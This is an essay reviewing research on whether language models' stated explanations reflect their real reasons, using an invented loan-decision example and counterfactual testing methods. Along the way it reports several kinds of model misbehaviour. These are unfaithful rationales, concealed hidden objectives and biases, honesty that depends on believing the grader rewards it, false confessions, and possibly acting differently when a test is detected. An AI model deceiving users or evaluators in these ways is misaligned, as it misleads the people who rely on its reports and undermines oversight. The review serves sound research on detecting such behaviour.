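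There is also evidence that ordinary training does not ruin explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make predictions about people, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then tried to predict what the first model would say about a similar person, with and without its explanation. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

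Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues also tested Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The gain generally rose over the later stages, which included training on preferences between answers, and reached 34.3% in the final version of the largest model.

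This counts against the idea that approval training always makes explanations less faithful, though it comes from one family of models and does not isolate the effect of approval. The tasks also gave the models little reason to hide anything, and Mayne and colleagues leave open what happens when models do have a reason. Much of the gain did not require self-knowledge, since explanations by *other* models that had given the same answer produced gains of 28% to 33%, compared with 30% to 36% for the models' own. Between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to the wrong conclusion.

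### Scoring an honest report separately

In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, a model that admitted using the solution risked a lower score for a correct answer. One remedy is to score the admission separately. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work at OpenAI that trained models to write a confession after their main answer. The reward for an honest confession did not depend on how well the model had done the task. If a lender's model were trained this way, admitting that the postcode had mattered would not reduce the score for its recommendation.

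*Split Personality Training* goes further by putting the honest reporter in a separate set of add-on weights, which is switched off while the model writes its main answer. Training the reporter therefore cannot change how the model does its ordinary work. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses a simpler approach with no separate reward, training GPT-4.1 on examples of admitting factual mistakes. The trained model also tended to admit to hidden objectives when questioned, even though its instructions pressured it to conceal them.

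Separate scoring removes a reason to hide the postcode, but someone must still decide which confessions are honest. A judge who reads only the confession can still assess only whether it sounds plausible. The reward that Cheah and colleagues used to train self-explanations avoids this problem because it depends on counterfactual tests.

A model might also be honest only when it expects honesty to be rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) changed what versions of an OpenAI model believed about their grader. In a version from late in training, the rate of broken promises dropped sharply, to 9%, when it believed that the grader explicitly rewarded honesty. An earlier version's behaviour depended much less on such beliefs. A lender who tested the late version in a setting where honesty obviously mattered could be misled about what it would tell an adviser.

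Confessions can be false, too. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations and promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four of these traits in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some of these confessions may have been accurate, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations.

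The formula for acceptance also applies to confessions. Suppose again that the odds are even that the postcode mattered, and that the model confesses 80% of the time when it did. If the model also confesses 20% of the time when the postcode did not matter, a confession raises the probability that the postcode mattered from 50% to 80%. If that false confession rate is only 2.5%, the probability rises to 97%.

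## Replacing acceptance with an examination

A model's admission that it used the postcode is another statement that someone has to check. Walton's theory includes a stage for checking, the examination dialogue, which uses probing questions. Walton and his co-author Bex used it for two different checks, but neither would have detected the model's false explanation in the loan case.

### Who gets examined

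In Walton's 2011 system, the examination tests the explainee's understanding. An adviser who had learned the false rationale thoroughly would pass.

Bex and Walton use the examination to test the explainer's story. They describe it as more adversarial than explaining, and suggest attacking inconsistencies in the explainer's earlier replies, much as a lawyer does with a witness. This is the check the adviser needs, but their diagram of the process shows when it happens:

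1. The explainee asks a why-question, and the explainer presents a story.
2. If the explainee finds an anomaly, meaning something in the story that does not add up, the explainer explains it.
3. If the explainee accepts the explanation, the dialogue stops.
4. If the explainee is not satisfied and probes deeper, the examination begins. Both parties make a series of moves, after which the story either holds up or fails.

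If a false rationale is plausible, the adviser finds no anomaly, accepts the explanation at step 3 and never reaches the examination at step 4.

Suppose the adviser hears 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful rationales, and sends those they don't accept to an examination that never makes a mistake. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the adviser accepts 60% of the unfaithful rationales, so 40 are examined and 60 are not. If the actual reasons are embarrassing, so that the adviser accepts only 20% of the faithful rationales, 80 of the 120 examinations will be of explainers who told the truth.

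Bex and Walton's example of a well-supported explanation includes independent evidence, which the loan conversation lacks. The space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather made the seals in its booster rockets brittle, which let flames escape and reach the main fuel tank. Engineers testified to the cold and the brittle seals, and their testimony supports that part of the explanation whether or not a listener already found it convincing. In the loan case, the nearest equivalent would be a record of what the model recommends when somebody changes the application.

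### An ending that does not depend on doubt

The lender could adopt a different stopping rule and keep a question about the model's reasons open until someone has tested the rationale. The lender would run the test whether the adviser says "that makes sense" or objects.

Someone other than the model first writes down what the rationale predicts for several altered applications. The lender then makes those alterations, runs the model on each and counts how many predictions came true. In the invented case, four tests might turn out like this:

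| Change to the application | What the employment rationale predicts | What the model recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Two more years in the job | Approve | Decline |
| The next postcode | Decline | Approve |
| Both of these changes | Approve | Approve |
| A longer surname | Decline | Decline |

The false employment rationale predicts two of the four results correctly. It is right on the last two rows because the postcode explanation makes the same predictions there. The two explanations differ only on the first two rows, and a lender who tested only surnames would give the employment rationale a perfect score.

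"Short employment record" is also too vague to test as it stands. It sets no minimum length, so the model could respond to a failed test by giving five years as the threshold. Questioning has a proper use here, because the adviser or the lender can press the model for a figure before the test and hold it to that figure afterwards.

Each run needs a new session without the rationale, because the model might otherwise recommend declining just to agree with what it had already said. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards explanations from which a second model can predict the first one's answers. It takes the same precaution by putting the original and altered questions to the model in separate calls.

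Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers and explanations for identical inputs, so a single change in its answer after a change of postcode might be due to chance.

Arcuschin and colleagues account for such accidents by comparing the directions of the flips. If an attribute has no influence, chance will still turn some refusals into approvals and about as many approvals into refusals. They report an influence only when flips in one direction clearly outnumber those in the other, and they require a larger imbalance when testing many attributes. The method would miss an attribute that helps some applicants and harms equally many others. For a single applicant, running that applicant's own file repeatedly is a better test.

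They also checked their procedure on cases where they knew the answer. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour some attribute, and either to state this bias in its reasoning or to keep it secret. The procedure exposed 34 of the 40 secret biases and identified the direction of each correctly. It missed the other six because the model that searched the reasoning for mentions of the bias misclassified ordinary financial language as an admission. The researchers created these biases through instructions, and a bias picked up in training may be subtler.

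### Why asking is weaker than running

It would be quicker to ask the model how it would have treated the altered applications. But in the loan case, the model could give two false answers that fit its rationale: that two more years in the job would have led to approval, and that a different postcode would have made no difference.

A model answers such a question by estimating what it would do, without running itself on the altered application. In an example from *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), a user asks a model what it would say to someone who introduced herself as Eliza. The model's estimate can differ from what it says when someone actually types that introduction.

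These estimates are often poor. Lindsey describes work by Laine and colleagues, who gave models scenarios where two decision rules applied equally well and asked which rule they would use. The models did only marginally better than chance. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), researchers asked models to alter some data so that the models' own prediction would change, and told them to first imagine seeing the revised data in a new context. The models tried to predict their own responses, but the researchers noticed anecdotally, without giving a count, that these predictions were often wrong.

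*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that language models' descriptions of themselves are generic. A lending model's statement that it weighs job stability, for instance, would fit almost any lending model. One of the study's alternatives to asking a model about itself is to run it through 25 scripted exchanges, twice each, while another model records whether it takes the action in question.

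Training can improve the estimates. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models on the results of experiments that edited prompts and checked what changed. The training carried over to questions about whether removing a hint would change an answer. But the training labels came from running the models, so this method still depends on first observing what the models do.

Further questioning in the style of Bex and Walton would test for contradictions. These are useful to find because they show that something needs correcting. For example, if the model cites the employment record and later answers that living in the next postcode would have brought approval, at least one of those statements is wrong. But a lack of contradictions proves little, because the model can work out consistent answers from the rationale already in the conversation, without any information about its actual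 reasons. Both liars and sincere confabulators can stay consistent when the story is as simple as a short employment record.

### Scoring explanations by what they predict

Researchers have been turning explanations into predictions for some years. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a measure called counterfactual simulatability, which checks whether a model does what its explanation leads readers to expect. For example, if a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too.

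In the paper's main example, GPT-4 said it would be hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said it would not be hard to find. The explanation for the BLT answer was sensible and contained no factual mistake, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 handled such questions.

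Chen and colleagues had language models write altered questions for each explanation, then discarded those for which the explanation implied no answer. They scored the explanation on the rest:

Precision = altered questions the model answered as a reader would expect / all altered questions with an expected answer

Generality = 1 − the average similarity between those altered questions

An explanation about all meat has higher generality than one about pork because it covers more varied questions. A high score on one measure does not guarantee a high score on the other, and the correlation between the two was close to zero.

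On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning, human readers' expectations were right about 80% of the time, ranging from 76.8% to 83.9% across the four combinations of model and explanation style. Explanations written before the answer did no better overall than those written afterwards, the kind the adviser received. These figures are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, and there was no comparison with readers who saw no explanation. Someone who knew only GPT-4's first answer might have guessed many of the others.

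The more lasting result is that people's ratings of how plausible the explanations were had almost no correlation with precision (0.012). A reader who found one explanation of an answer more plausible than another had therefore learned practically nothing about which would better predict the model. The raters agreed with each other moderately (correlation 0.388), so noise in the ratings cannot account for a figure so close to zero. In the literature discussed here, this result comes closest to directly measuring whether approval tracks faithfulness, at least if predicting the model counts as being faithful.

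### The positive case and the pedestrians

The experiment by Mayne and colleagues described earlier, in which explanations delivered 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in predictions, includes the comparison that Chen and colleagues lacked. It used five predictor models. For the altered questions, Mayne and colleagues paired each record from six well-known datasets about health, income, employment and bank marketing with another real record that differed in at most two features. A seventh dataset, of moral dilemmas, brought the total to 7,000 pairs.

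The explanations raised accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. As a share of the possible improvement, the gain ranged from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. An average therefore gives little indication of how far to trust a model's explanations of loan decisions, which were not among the tasks.

Larger models did not always explain themselves better. The gain rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among the Gemma 3 models, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend. Having models reason for longer brought little further benefit. Mayne and colleagues suggest that very weak models explain themselves badly and that size makes little difference once models reach a modest level of ability.

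Some of the remaining error, though less than half, comes from models that do not answer consistently, which no explanation could fix. Mayne and colleagues estimated how well a perfect predictor could do by asking two models the same questions many times. For Qwen3-32B, the highest possible gain was 77.8%, and the explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%.

The moral dilemmas include a clear example of a model contradicting its explanation. A car can continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, so the four men died both times. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

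Many readers would accept GPT-5.2's principle, and philosophers have defended versions of it. The explanation doesn't mention the pedestrians' sex or look evasive. A second run showed that the stated principle did not settle both choices, and it would have shown this even to a reader who was satisfied with the first answer. Each model answered each question only once, so one pair of answers cannot show how often GPT-5.2 does this.

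Mayne and colleagues mostly did not find that models' explanations were worst where the real reasons might be discreditable. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more likely to mislead every predictor if the altered record changed education or occupation, while changes of race, sex or age made no difference. A lender should therefore test a model's explanations against changes in education and occupation as well as changes in race, sex and age.

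### Dialogue in which the answers come from the model

Conversation can still be useful. For *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems* (2024), Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues recruited 200 people to learn how a program predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the available explanations, and the other got explanations by choosing questions from a list in a chat window. Participants first predicted the incomes of a set of people, to measure their own intuitions, and at the end predicted the program's answers for the same set.

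After exclusions, 107 participants remained. The two groups started out about equal, but those who could ask questions ended up better at predicting the program (p = 0.004). They did not feel that they understood it better, so a developer who relied on participants' self-reports would have concluded that the dialogue added nothing.

The participants who learned most made particular use of the question of what would happen if a single attribute changed and the rest stayed the same. Yet both the strongest and the weakest participants rated this question the least useful. If the lender chose which tests to keep based on explainees' satisfaction, it might well drop the question about the postcode.

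The program was a conventional classifier rather than a language model, and separate software worked out the answers, in this case by changing the attribute and running the classifier again. The adviser's chat window looks similar, but its replies are the model's own account of itself. The study's result is also less secure than it appears from the p-value, because Mindlin and colleagues excluded people who justified their final predictions with an attribute that they should have learned was irrelevant. This removed some of the people who understood least, although the two groups ended up almost the same size.

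### Testing claims before the explainee hears them

A system could also run the tests before it replies. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built one that explains the decisions of programs trained to play Crafter, a survival game. A language model drafts an explanation and splits it into separate claims. The system then tests the doubtful claims by editing the state of the game and running the player program again. For example, if the draft says that the player made a stone pickaxe because it wanted iron, but the player still makes the pickaxe after the iron is removed, the system removes or rewrites the claim. It may keep claims that the tests cannot settle only if it marks them as uncertain.

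Kim and colleagues scored each explanation by having another language model derive five predictions from it, then running the player program to see which came true.

| | Predictions that came true | Relevance to the question | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft without tests | 17% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Draft revised after reflection only | 18% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Draft revised after tests | 46% | 0.98 | 0.97 |

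The middle row shows the automated version of asking the model whether it is sure. The language model reviewed and revised its draft without running the player program. This barely improved the results. The ratings for relevance and fluency, which also came from a language model, would not have helped anyone identify which explanations had been tested.

The tested explanations had an advantage because Kim and colleagues scored them with the same kind of experiment that the system had used to revise them. An explanation that makes a few simple claims may also lead to predictions that are easier to get right than one that describes a broad strategy. Even so, more than half of the predictions failed. The result supports testing claims over rethinking them, but it does not show that the claims that passed are reliable. Kim and colleagues warn against treating "verified" as a guarantee.

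The method processes about two and a half times as much text as the same system without tests. Resubmitting one application a few dozen times would usually cost a lender little compared with a wrongly refused loan.

### What sixty successes would show

Suppose the lender draws 60 applications at random from those the model declined while citing a short employment record. It lengthens the record in each and runs the model again. The rationale predicts approval every time, and every time the model recommends approval. If a proportion *p* of such predictions would fail, the chance of 60 successes in a row is:

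(1 − *p*)⁶⁰

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The lender can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5%. If it were 5% or more, 60 successes in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. For *n* tests without a failure, the upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. One failure among the 60 would raise the limit to about 7.7%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 successes without a failure.

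The calculation needs independent tests, so running one application 60 times cannot replace testing 60 applicants. The limit also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as those tested. If 1% of declined applicants live in the unlucky postcode, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them. The lender's limit would be correct, but the rationale given to the adviser's client would still be false, and only a test of the client's own file would reveal this.

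The 60 successes also concern only one prediction, that a longer record brings approval, so they do not show that postcodes have no effect. Suppose the model declines applicants only when they have a short record *and* live in a certain postcode. Changing either one would then bring approval, and the employment rationale would pass this test while leaving out half of the reason.

### What behavioural tests cannot settle

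Passing every test would still not prove that the rationale describes the computation. The model in the earlier example, which treats short records as a sign of youth, would pass the employment test each time. Kim and colleagues show two of their player programs choosing the same action in the same situation under different learned rules. An observer who saw only that situation could not tell which rule a program had followed.

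An explainer can even score well without knowing anything about the model. Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of programs that made predictions from three familiar datasets. On data about criminal reoffending, a language model with no access to the program produced explanations that gave the right prediction 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This worked because the program had learned roughly what anyone would expect. When the researchers removed the most important feature, the number of prior crimes, and retrained the program, the score fell to 54%. Similarly, if a lending model mostly behaves as people expect, generic explanations of it will look faithful except when it does something unexpected.

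The results depend on who chooses the tests, because Arcuschin and colleagues' method can detect only influences that a person or model has proposed. Altered applications may also differ in more than the intended way, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the attributes they had planned to test after a quality check. Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial edits by using real records, and they allow two features to differ to detect reasons that work in combination. But when two features change together, it is harder to tell which one affected the outcome. For the adviser's client, the lender would need to test both single changes and combinations.

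A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. Mayne and colleagues saw occasional signs that models suspected they were being evaluated. If a model ignored postcodes only when it detected a test, all 60 tests could succeed, but the limit of 5% would not apply to ordinary applications because the tested cases would no longer resemble them. The lender is better placed than most researchers to avoid this problem, because it can send the altered files through the same channel as real ones, where an application with a different postcode looks like any other. Careless edits would make the test easier to detect. In the pair of applications about religion described earlier, the editing software gave a Hindu affiliation to an applicant named Miguel Garcia, a combination that Arcuschin and colleagues call unlikely.

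Evidence from inside the model can distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions. Researchers who suspected that the model was inferring age from the employment record could look for a pattern of internal activity that represents the applicant's age, then suppress it while leaving the application unchanged. If the recommendation changed, the inferred age would have contributed to the refusal. Arcuschin and colleagues say that their own method cannot trace this process because it uses only inputs and outputs. They cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which internal representations of demographic traits caused similar biases in hiring decisions. Internal evidence could also suggest influences that nobody had thought to test, or show whether classifying the application as a possible test affects the model's recommendation.

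It cannot replace the behavioural tests, because a representation of age, like a trace of the postcode, may be present without affecting the recommendation. Researchers may also fail to find the pattern, or suppress more than they intended.
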